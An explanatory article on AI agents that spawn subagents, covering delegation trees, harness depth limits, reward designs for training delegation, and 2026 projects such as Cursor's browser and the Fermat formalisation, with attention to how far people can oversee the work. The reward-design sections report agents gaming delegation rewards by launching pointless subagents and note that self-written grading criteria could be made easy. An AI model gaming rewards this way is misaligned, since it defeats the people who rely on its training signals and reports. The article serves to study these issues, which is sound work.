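# Agents that spawn further agents: recursive delegation and human control of AI-produced work

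## What is an agent that spawns further agents?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search, sees the result, and repeats this until it judges its task done. Some agents have a tool for starting other agents. They can give each new agent part of their task and combine the results, and in some systems the new agents can start agents of their own. Programmers use this arrangement mostly for large software jobs and for research across many sources. It also separates the person who sets a goal from the agents that do the work, which raises questions about human control.

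*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with travel planning. Suppose a couple asks for six weeks by rail from Lisbon to Istanbul, for at most 6,000 euros. The agent that receives this request is the *root agent*. It starts two *subagents*, one for the route and one for lodging, and so becomes their *parent agent*. The route agent starts two more subagents, for the western and eastern halves of the journey. The lodging agent also starts two, one to search for rooms and one to add up the cost. These last four don't delegate, so they are *leaf agents*. Now suppose the agent for the eastern half finds that one leg has no train on Sundays and picks a bus. It reports the bus but not the reason. The route agent copies the bus into its timetable, the root agent merges the timetable with the hotels, and the couple receives an itinerary with a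 bus on day 31.

*Decomposition* is splitting a goal into smaller tasks and combining the results. The *delegation tree* is the record of which agent started which, with the root agent at the top. The couple's tree has seven agents. *Delegation depth* is the number of handovers between the root agent and a given subagent, so the route agent is at depth 1 and the agent that chose the bus is at depth 2. Delegation is *recursive* when subagents may start subagents, as they may here.

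A model cannot start anything by itself, because it only produces text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces limits. When the model's output contains a request for a subagent, the harness starts a second loop and gives it the task that the parent agent wrote. In Gandhi and colleagues' system, the request is a line of code that calls a function with a goal and later receives the subagent's output. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), the parent agent can write a whole script, which can start thousands of subagents at once. Because the harness is conventional code, it can also block such requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enforces a depth limit by withholding the spawning tool from ordinary subagents that have reached that limit.

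### Why builders do it

Agents most often spawn subagents to save room in their *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words), and long jobs fill it up. Anthropic points out in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* that every file an agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in the window, which makes the work slower and more expensive. A subagent normally starts with a fresh window, and only its report takes up space in the parent's.

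Gandhi and colleagues measured how much delegation helps in a crafting game where many ingredients must themselves be crafted first. They trained two versions of a small model, one that worked alone and one that could delegate. With a context window of 8,000 tokens, the lone agent solved 24% of the tasks and the delegating agent solved 95%. With a window large enough for every task, the lone agent solved 73% and the delegating agent 96%. The extra room in the context window therefore explains most of delegation's advantage, but not all of it. Even with the larger window, the lone agent solved only 20% of the hardest tasks, while the delegating agent solved 88%.

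Subagents can also work at the same time. On the hardest crafting tasks that both versions solved, the delegating agent finished 2.5 times faster even though it took nearly three times as many steps. This speedup depends on being able to split the task into independent parts. On web research questions where each search depended on the previous answer, the delegating agent solved more (40% against 24% of 50 questions) but took 18 times as long on the questions both could answer. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends using a single agent when each step depends on the last.

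Subagents can also specialise, because a harness can give each one its own instructions, its own tools and even a different model. Claude Code comes with a search agent that lacks the file-editing tools. In OpenAI's guide, three agents read the same change to a program, one looking for errors, one for security holes and one for missing tests.

Subagents cost money to run. Cursor's *Subagents*, a guide for users of its code editor, estimates that five subagents working in parallel use roughly five times the tokens of one agent. *Spine* (2026) points out that splitting work more finely raises the cost further, because each additional subtask given to a subagent means another agent to run and more messages to pass.

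### Neighbouring arrangements

Many AI systems divide work into parts without any agent deciding on the division. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents ("scaffold" is another word for harness) and found designs ranging from fixed pipelines to elaborate searches. The Agentless pipeline locates the faulty code, writes several repairs and ranks them, always in the order its programmers set. In recursive delegation, the models choose the parts as they work. A person can therefore inspect a pipeline's plan before it runs, but a delegation tree has no definite shape until the agents have made it.

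An agent that spawns further agents also differs from a team of equals. Lumer and Paul contrast their design with AutoGen, a framework in which agents coordinate through a shared thread of messages. In Lumer and Paul's design, subagents cannot communicate with one another and see only what their parent passes down. The distinction is less clear in commercial products. OpenAI's developer interface, for example, builds a tree of agents but also lets them send each other messages.

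A subagent is one more run of a model inside a harness that somebody operates, and it usually ends when it has reported back. Gandhi and colleagues describe it as a new instance of the same agent. This differs from what security researchers call self-replication, in which an agent copies itself to other machines and keeps running there without its owner's consent. Cursor can run a subagent on a separate machine in the cloud, but it does so through the customer's own account.

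Delegation by itself does not make AI better at anything in the long run. *Harness^2* (2026) describes repeated improvement instead, in which an agent refines its own harness during a task and afterwards updates the method it uses for refining. The paper calls this "recursive agent harnessing", which is easy to confuse with "recursive agent harness", Lumer and Paul's term for an agent that starts agents. The two ideas can be combined by giving a delegation tree the job of designing a better AI system.

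### From contract nets to coding agents

The idea is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules for a group of computers to share a problem, and demonstrated them on a task of combining readings from scattered sensors. A machine with a task to hand out, called the manager, announced it, other machines bid for it, and the manager awarded a contract. The contractor could split its task further and award subcontracts, becoming a manager itself. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) described the participants as decentralised and loosely coupled, but present-day subagents are neither. The machines in a contract net existed before the contract and could decline to bid, while a subagent is created by its parent agent to do a task and starts with whatever information the parent gives it.

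AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, introduced a wide public to agents that split up goals. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a user's goal into subtasks and worked through them in turn, often getting stuck in loops and running up large bills. Research systems such as ADaPT, THREAD and ReDel soon split tasks over several levels, and makers of coding agents turned subagents into an everyday tool. OpenAI made them generally available in its coding agent Codex on 16 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*). Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study could start subagents, each by a different mechanism. Subagents in Claude Code could not at first start their own, but version 2.1.172 changed that, according to the blog claudefa.st. Developers have since run trees far larger than the couple's seven agents and have begun to train models specifically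 to delegate.

### How large a tree can get

Suppose every agent that delegates starts b subagents, and the tree goes down to depth d. There is one root agent, then b agents at depth 1, b² at depth 2, and so on down to b^d leaf agents. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

Multiplying the sum by b and subtracting the original sum leaves b^(d+1) − 1, and dividing that by b − 1 gives the short form (for any b above 1). With five subagents per agent and a depth of three, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With ten subagents per agent and a depth of four, it has 11,111, though the person who set the goal still talks to only one of them.

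Most of those agents are leaves, the agents at the deepest level of the tree, furthest from the person. Leaves make up 125 of the 156 agents (80%) in the smaller tree and 90% of the 11,111 in the larger one. When a leaf at depth 4 reports a finding, four other agents, including the root, combine and shorten reports before the person reads anything.

In practice, settings determine how many layers of subagents an agent can create and how many can run at once. Codex allows one layer by default, Cursor two and Claude Code three. In *Subagents*, its guide for Codex users, OpenAI warns that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of spawning. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows five layers and up to five active subagents per agent, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Those limits permit a tree of 3,906 agents, counting the one at the top. OpenAI's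 developer interface has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents, though by default only three can be active at a time. Claude Code normally stops starting new subagents when 20 are running, but it also has no limit on the total over a session.

These are upper limits, and real trees are usually lopsided and smaller. When Gandhi and colleagues had agents answer questions about very long transcripts, the root agent in nearly all the successful runs cut the text into chunks and handed them to a single layer of subagents. But limiting depth alone does little to keep the number of agents down, because a single layer can be very large. Lumer and Paul describe a document with 1,772 entries in which every entry gets its own subagent, so one round of delegation produces a tree of 1,773 agents.

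### Where the person stands

A person can supervise such a tree more or less closely. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve a step before it takes effect. In Claude Code, when a subagent reaches an action that needs permission, the request appears in the person's main session with the subagent's name. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and can intervene, but the work does not wait for approval. Claude Code also supports this by displaying nested subagents as a tree and letting the user open a subagent's transcript or stop it while it runs. A person is *out of the loop* when the agents act without approval and nobody is watching, so the person sees only the outcome. Even then, some actions can be blocked. When Codex runs with nobody there to ask, an action that needs fresh approval fails, and the parent agent receives the error.

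One run can mix all of these. The couple might insist on approving every payment, glance at the hotel search now and then, and never look at the timetables. Approval doesn't guarantee much insight either, since a person who clicks "yes" for an agent at depth 3 may never have read the instruction that agent is following. If the person picks an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it everywhere in that session, including the main conversation, and not just to the subagent that triggered the prompt.

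"Losing control" can mean losing knowledge of what the agents did, understanding of the result, or the power to change it. A person can lose any one of these without losing the others.

The couple does not know that the bus replaced a train, or that leaving a day earlier might have let them take the train. Asking the root agent may not help, because it may not have this information either. In Lumer and Paul's system, a parent agent that uses a script to start subagents receives their combined output but none of their intermediate reasoning. In OpenClaw, each agent sees reports only from the subagents directly below it. The details may still be on disk. Claude Code, for example, saves a transcript for every subagent and deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. But somebody would have to read the transcripts, and at five minutes each, that takes 13 hours for a tree of 156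 agents and 926 hours for a tree of 11,111.

Understanding is harder to recover, because a complete record does not provide it. A programmer might read every change that a hundred agents made to a piece of software and still be unable to explain why the whole program works, or what would break if one part changed. *Formal verification*, in which a computer checks that a proof or program meets a precisely written statement, can show that a result is correct without anyone understanding it. Conversely, a mathematician may fully understand a finished proof without knowing which agent found the key step, or how.

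A person's power to change the result depends partly on the world outside the harness. If the agents have bought non-refundable tickets, the couple may know and fully understand the whole plan and still be stuck with the bus. Someone who knows and understands very little may still be able to stop the agents. In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent also cancels the agents below it, whether or not the person knew they were there, but it doesn't undo emails the agents have already sent.

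## How does an agent split a goal and hand out the parts?

Partway through its own work, the route agent wrote the instructions for the agent that put the couple on a bus, and nobody read them before the new agent started. The model chooses how to split the goal, but people have some influence over the instructions it writes. The builders of a harness write general advice about when and how to delegate, and some developers train models to delegate better.

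### One delegation, step by step

A parent agent first decides whether to delegate, and its builders' standing instructions influence that decision. In the crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues used, the instructions strongly recommend delegating intermediate ingredients to subagents. For questions about long transcripts, the instructions forbid subagents when the text has 32,000 characters or fewer and tell the agent to read it directly.

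If the parent delegates, it has to describe the new agent and its job. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage subagents, lists four things to specify: a role, a model, a set of tools, and a prompt with the subtask or local context. For the eastern half of the rail trip, the route agent might ask for a timetable researcher that runs on a cheap model, can search the web but not pay for anything, and has the task "Plan the journey from Vienna to Istanbul for days 22 to 42."

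Gandhi and colleagues' harness asks for less. Its spawning call is the Python function `launch_subagent`. In the crafting game, a parent that needs four planks and three ropes could write:

```
results = await asyncio.gather(
    launch_subagent({"plank": 4}, 20),
    launch_subagent({"rope": 3}, 15),
)
```

The numbers 20 and 15 are the two subagents' step limits. The `gather` command starts both subagents at once and waits for both to finish. If the ropes depended on the planks, the parent would launch the plank agent, wait for its result, and then launch the rope agent. In testing, the trained agents ran 84% of their crafting subagents in parallel, but under 2% of their web research subagents, because each search usually depended on the one before.

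How much information a subagent gets about the wider job also varies. In the crafting game, it shares the parent's inventory, so the parent doesn't need to describe what is in stock. For transcripts, the parent passes a goal and a chunk of the text. For web research, the parent passes only a goal, so the subagent gets no information about the wider question beyond what the parent includes in that goal.

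Coding agents have similar tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one called `spawn_subagent`. Each subagent can run for only a limited number of rounds. Subagents originally had all of the main agent's tools, but the developers later removed their access to the to-do list so that several agents could not change it at once. When the main agent makes several spawning calls in one response, the harness runs those subagents in parallel.

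The parent then has to combine the subagents' outputs into one. In Gandhi and colleagues' harness, a subagent can return any Python object, such as a number or a list, and the parent can store it, process it with code or pass it to another subagent. In Lumer, Paul and colleagues' system, each subagent writes a structured record to a file, and the parent's script combines the records. The terminal agent is instructed to write a single answer arranged by topic rather than summarize each subagent's report. Such an answer is easier to read, but a person can't tell from it alone which subagent supplied which part.

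### What the parent hands over

Systems differ in how much a subagent can do with its part. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a subagent is a model call that, by default, has no tools and cannot make further calls. The harness stores the user's whole text as a variable in a programming environment. The root model receives only the text's length and a short excerpt, and it writes code that splits the text and sends pieces to subagents. Because code can loop, the root model can cover every piece of a long text, or every pair of pieces, without writing out each request.

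In one of their tests, models answer questions about pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and GPT-5 with one layer of calls to other models scored 58.0. Delegation accounts for only part of this gain, since a version that could process the text with code but could not call other models scored 43.9. On questions about large collections of code, the open model Qwen3-Coder did best without delegation, scoring 66.0 against 56.0 with one layer of calls.

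Lumer and colleagues instead give each subagent a whole harness, with file access, code execution and web search. For up to five items, the parent starts subagents with individual tool calls. For more, it writes a script to start them, which gets around the limit on tool calls per turn. On 199 questions about synthetic documents of up to 4 million tokens, this design scored 81.4% with GPT-5. Earlier published results with the same model were 71.8% for a Codex coding agent working alone and 64.4% for a recursive language model.

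Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, because the model was the same. But they did not measure token use, so some of the gain may come from doing more work on each question. They also report that a few parents skipped the script and answered directly, mostly on longer documents. This contradicts their statement elsewhere in the paper that every run produced a script.

### Rewarding an agent for delegating well

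Access to subagents does not make a model good at using them. When Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, gave a small model the option to delegate in the crafting game, its success rate rose only from 23% to 26%. Training the model to work alone brought the rate to 33%, while training it to delegate, by Gandhi and colleagues' method, brought it to 69%.

That method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices behind high rewards more likely. The same model plays every part, from the root agent to the leaves, and each agent in the tree receives its own reward:

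R = s + λ × (k/n)

Here s is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1. The agent directly started n subagents, k of which succeeded, and λ (lambda) sets how much their success counts. An agent that starts no subagents receives only s.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and an agent starts three subagents, two of which succeed. If the agent solves its task, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If it fails, its reward is about 0.27. An agent that solves the task without starting subagents receives 1.

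The formula uses the share of subtasks solved because rewarding the number would encourage the agent to add pointless ones. If the formula used the number, the same agent would receive 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, and each further solved subtask would add 0.4. Solving ten trivial subtasks would bring the reward to 5. Using the share limits the reward to 1.4.

When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents with the count, the agents launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary jobs, and their success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. Training with the share stayed stable. The share can still be exploited, though, because an agent that solves its task and hands out a single trivial subtask also receives the full 1.4.

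Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero, which removes the bonus, in two of their three main experiments, the crafting game and web research. In the crafting game, the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from its own attempts. They used λ = 0.4 only in the transcript experiment, to get delegation started.

The reward also requires a way to judge whether a subtask succeeded. In the crafting game, a program checks whether the item exists. For transcripts and web research, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the result. For web research, its instructions are to fail an agent that passes nearly its whole goal to a subagent without usefully splitting it, even if the final answer is correct.

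During training, RAO runs eight separate trees for each task and compares every agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other seven trees. If that average is 0.5, the agent with a reward of 1.27 is 0.77 above it, so training makes its choices more likely. A subagent deep in the tree can be reinforced in this way even if the root agent failed.

Without a correction, the many agents at the deeper levels would dominate the training, so RAO gives each level the same total weight. In a batch with 1 root agent, 5 agents at depth 1 and 25 at depth 2, the weights per agent are about 10.3, 2.1 and 0.4. After 100 training steps on medium-difficulty crafting tasks, the full method solved 89% of the tasks. It solved 75% without the weighting, 79% when every subagent received the root agent's reward, and 61% with both changes.

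Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained only the orchestrator, the agent at the top of its "agent swarm", and left the subagents unchanged, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot reasoned that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts: the quality of the result, a bonus for starting subagents, and a bonus for the share of subtasks the subagents finished. Moonshot added the first bonus because orchestrators tended to end up doing everything themselves. But an orchestrator could earn that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the work in any meaningful way, and the second bonus was meant to discourage this. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

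Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, measured in what it calls critical steps. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 11. Splitting the 10-step job evenly between two subagents lowers it to 7, because the slowest subagent now takes 6 steps. Adding another subagent with three steps of busywork leaves the count unchanged, so the orchestrator saves no time by creating unnecessary subagents.

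### What trained delegation achieved

Gandhi and colleagues tested RAO on three kinds of task. In each row of the table, the lone agent and the delegating agent started from the same model but were trained separately.

| Task | Model | Depth limit in training | Depth limit in testing | Lone agent | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game (TextCraft-Synth), large context window | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 6 | 12 | 73% solved | 96% solved |
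| Questions about long transcripts (Oolong-Real) | Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 2 | 2 | 0.20 average score | 0.32 average score |
| Web research (DeepDive) | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | 24% solved | 40% solved |

The lone agent solved only 48% of the hardest crafting tasks, even though it had 25 tries at each and a task counted as solved if any try worked. The delegating agent solved 88% with a single run at each task, and took about half as many steps.

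Delegation reduced token use on one kind of task and increased it on another. On hard crafting tasks that both agents solved, the delegating agent used 1.2 million tokens and the lone agent used 8.6 million, because a lone agent has to reprocess its whole growing history at every step. On web research questions that both solved, the delegating agent used about 561,000 tokens and the lone agent about 20,000.

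The gap between the two agents on transcripts in the table partly reflects the context limit used in training. That limit was 32,000 tokens, and the transcripts had at least 55,000, so the lone agent could never read a whole transcript while it was learning. It searched for keywords instead, which was 14 times faster than delegating but less accurate. The delegating agent had trouble with the limit too. For part of training, it printed whole transcripts into its own context window, before it went back to handing out chunks.

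Delegation brought no lasting gain on easy tasks. Gandhi and colleagues also trained agents to answer questions by finding a single relevant email. The delegating agent learned faster at first, but the lone agent caught up. On the easiest crafting tasks, both agents solved nearly everything, and the lone agent took 6.6 seconds against the delegating agent's 8.8.

*Kimi K2.5* reports gains from a single layer of subagents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the model scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% alone. Most of that gap closed when the lone agent discarded old material as its context filled up, which raised its score to 74.9%. On WideSearch, which asks for large amounts of information from many sources, the model scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.7% alone, and it reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster with subagents.

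Kimi's launch announcement gives an upper limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per job. On BrowseComp, the main agent could take at most 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. For the later K2.6, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and describes the resulting organisation as designed "by AI itself". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) rates the evidence for the K2.6 figures as slightly weaker because they come from a company blog and product material, not a technical report.

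### Whether more layers help

Kimi's orchestrator delegates only one level down, while RAO's agents learned to go deeper when the task required it. They trained only on crafting tasks of medium difficulty, with at most six levels of delegation, but in testing they built trees up to ten levels deep for harder tasks. In web research, the delegating agent went to a depth of 4, the maximum allowed, on questions that only it solved, and to an average depth of 2.9 on questions that an agent working alone could also solve.

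Results for models without such training are mixed. Zhang and colleagues raised the depth limit from one to two and then three. GPT-5's score on the questions about pairs of entries rose from 58.0 to 65.5 and then 76.0. Qwen3-Coder got better at searching a large set of documents, but its score on questions about code fell from 56.0 to 54.0 and then 44.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poorer results to programming mistakes, because it often wrote code that would not run and more layers created more chances for this to happen.

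*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion led the models to make redundant calls, break the required output format and use far more time and tokens. Extra layers therefore seem to help when the task itself has many levels and the model can delegate reliably, through training or general ability. A product's depth limit may allow more layers even when these conditions aren't met.

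### Solved subtasks and the right subtasks

Suppose the root agent in the travel example never asks any subagent to check visa rules. Every subagent could do its job perfectly, and border guards could still turn the couple back. A reward for solved subtasks would not reflect the omission, because it covers only the subtasks the parent thought of. Lyu and colleagues make the general point that such a reward doesn't measure whether the parent created the right subtasks.

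In the Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA) method, the parent writes down the criteria for success before the subagent starts, and cannot change them afterwards to suit the result. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For the eastern half of the journey, the route agent might give 0.5 to arriving by day 42, 0.3 to staying within budget and 0.2 to travelling by rail. An itinerary with one bus might fully meet the time and budget criteria and half meet the rail criterion, for a score of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. A subagent that didn't finish its job would score zero.

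The same model writes the criteria, does the work and grades the work against them. If training rewarded high scores, the model could learn to write easy criteria. Lyu and colleagues therefore had it attempt the same subtask eight times and used an outside check to determine which attempts succeeded. They rewarded criteria that ranked the successes above the failures.

SERA also rewards the way a job is split. If the whole job succeeds, each delegation gets a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaf agents that lie below it. If the job fails, no delegation gets a reward. In the couple's tree, two of the four leaf agents work under the route agent, so if the trip succeeded, the root agent would get 0.5 for delegating to the route agent. This measure is rough, because spreading the same route work over six leaf agents would raise the fraction to 6 out of 8, or 0.75, without improving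 the trip.

Lyu and colleagues compared SERA with RAO on a 4-billion-parameter model with a depth limit of 3. Average success rose from 68.9% with RAO to 74.3% with SERA in the crafting game, and from 51.9% to 65.1% in a cooking game where agents share ingredients and tools. Most of the improvement came from training the model to write good criteria. The reward for splitting added 4.8 points in the cooking game, where subtasks often interfere with each other, but made no clear difference in the crafting game. SERA also needed fewer calls to an outside judge model, about 36,000 in the cooking game compared with RAO's 148,000. The evidence is limited to one small model and two artificial games. In both games, a program can check whether the whole job succeeded, but few people who ask for a travel plan or a research report have such a program.

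How an agent splits a goal can matter as much as whether it can delegate. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interlocking pieces. The model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could delegate, and 65.6% when it also had hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, delegation without hints cut the success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%. In a separate test, the researchers found that agents often recovered from a bad first split, but that it still affected the final result.

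Someone with time to read only a little of a delegation tree's output could therefore reasonably start with the root agent's first set of subtasks. SERA's criteria would also be worth reading, because they are in plain language and are written before the work begins. But if a parent agent has misunderstood the goal, its criteria won't correct the mistake. If the route agent had left rail travel out of its criteria, the bus would have received full marks.

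## How much real work has been done this way, and what did people still do?

In the experiments described so far, agents mostly played games and answered benchmark questions. During 2026, teams of agents also wrote a web browser, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The teams ranged from dozens of agents to about 10,000.

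The size of a team is a poor guide to how many levels of delegation it has. In at least two of these projects, people chose the team's makeup before work began, and the agents then shared work through a database or messages.

| Project | Agents at once | Length of run | Delegation depth | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds | Close to a week | Not published, but planners could start sub-planners | Automated tests, and outsiders who ran it |
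| Fermat's Last Theorem, August run | Dozens | 11 days | Not published | Proof checker and independent recheck |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1,000-agent run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 1, from a lead to its helpers | Proof checker and automatic grader |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the successful group | 88 hours, then 17 for formal verification | Not published | Proof checker |

### Cursor's browser

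Cursor wanted to know whether agents could take on software projects that usually take a human team months. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company first gave the agents equal roles and had them coordinate through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. An agent was supposed to hold a lock on the file while changing it, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task.

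Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three.

Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and the system rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was sturdier, but the agents still had nobody in charge, so they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work, so the code kept changing for long periods without progress.

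The design that worked gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers picked up tasks, finished them and added their changes to the shared code without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin found that these fresh starts were still necessary because agents drifted from the goal or focused too narrowly on one part of it.

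To build a browser, a planner might start a sub-planner for page layout, which might start another for tables, and a worker might then pick up the task of calculating column widths. Lin does not report how many levels of planners the agents created. Handovers are also harder to count here than in the couple's tree, because workers pick up tasks that planners have written, and a planner doesn't have to start a worker for each task.

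People at Cursor chose the goal, designed the roles and wrote the prompts. Lin considers the prompts more important than the harness or the model, and finding wording that made the agents coordinate and stay focused took extensive experimentation. Cursor also chose a model for each role, after finding that the general model GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for coding. Lin writes about watching the agents work but mentions no human decisions during the week of the browser run, which suggests that people were on the loop at most.

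Cursor had also tried using an integrator to handle quality control and settle conflicts between changes. It dropped the role because the integrator caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could settle conflicts themselves. This made the system faster, but it also removed a convenient point at which a person could have inspected the work before it was merged.

The agents wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. When Cursor announced the browser in January 2026, many programmers were sceptical, with some reason. Willison (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of Lin's post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, recounts that the project's automated checks were failing and that the code was published without build instructions. Lin's post includes the number of lines but not the state of those checks.

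Cursor soon added instructions. Willison followed them and got a working browser window, with a garbled name on its tab. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons were unstyled and a huge plus sign floated near one. Willison's own site was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared in several wrong places. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents had written their own rendering engine instead of wrapping an existing one. Willison was impressed, but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

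A browser is also a favourable test in one respect, because standards bodies have already specified in detail what it should do, and the project's files included several of those specifications. Most software has no public document that defines correct behaviour. Willison had earlier predicted that AI would build a browser by 2029, partly because ready-made test suites would make the job much easier.

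In another Cursor project, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own editor code from one programming framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Lin says it still needs careful review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 532 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read the added lines alone.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

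Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. A reviewer's question had exposed a gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took about a year. The published proof is 129 pages long and skips steps that specialists find obvious. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, whose software then checks the logic. Mathematicians expected formalising the proof to take years.

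Anthropic set its model Claude to work on the problem in August 2026. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared plan of what remains to be proved. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

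Suppose an agent wants to prove statement T and sees that T would follow from two simpler statements, A and B. It posts A and B on the platform, along with a proof that together they imply T. Another agent can then prove A while a third splits B into smaller pieces. Any agent can ask which pieces are ready to work on. When the last missing piece has a proof, the platform marks B and then T as proved.

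This is a tree of statements rather than a delegation tree. An agent may find a statement at the bottom by querying the platform, then prove it without any parent agent having assigned it. The statement tree can therefore be very deep even if no agent ever starts another. Anthropic's published accounts describe a team of agents working in parallel in a harness based on Claude Code, but give no delegation depth.

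According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities. For example, Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set up the project, told them that one mathematical object "sounds high priority". A human reviewer also pointed out that, for one step, the agents had followed a different argument from the one mathematicians usually cite. An agent reread the finished proof and agreed.

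The agents got much more than that from earlier human work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's proof. They used the plan of an Imperial College London project for the opening steps, and adapted 106 files from that project and one other. They also built on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. So the agents had an established approach to follow, though much of the detail was missing.

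The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines of code. The agents completed nearly two of those theorems a minute, day and night, so Peng and the others involved could not have examined each one. Other agents did much of the checking. They usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early.

The reviewers made mistakes too. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, after an objection, a reviewer reconsidered another lemma it had approved and found that it was also false. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, so these errors did not threaten the final theorem. But a false lemma can waste a lot of work, because agents may spend hours trying to prove it or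 build other parts of the plan on it.

The agents were bad at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan listed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that night. Later, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step listed in the plan as taking weeks. Someone who used such estimates to decide when to check the work could easily check only after it was finished.

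On 17 August, shortly after 10 p.m., the platform marked the whole theorem as proved. When someone on the team asked in the group chat whether it was really finished, a Claude agent replied that an independent recheck was still to come. The agent was right to be cautious, because Prove2Me checks each statement separately and assumes that the statements it depends on are true. If statement A depended on B and B depended on A, both could pass without a real proof of either. The recheck therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and confirmed, among other things, that the dependencies were not circular.

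The proof passed the recheck. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who started the project at Imperial, also reviewed the result and said it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The code is 13 million lines long, and it is unclear whether a person could learn anything from it.

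### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

Anthropic then had a much larger team of 1,000 agents prove the theorem again, without Prove2Me or steering from a researcher. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the August team. They used roughly two billion output tokens, a third as many, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

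Anthropic assigned one agent to lead this team and the other 999 to help. It told the lead to split the problem and hand out the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear, so work passed down only one level. Because Anthropic had fixed the number of agents and their roles, the run shows that a lead and 999 helpers can finish a large job, but not that agents can build a good hierarchy for themselves.

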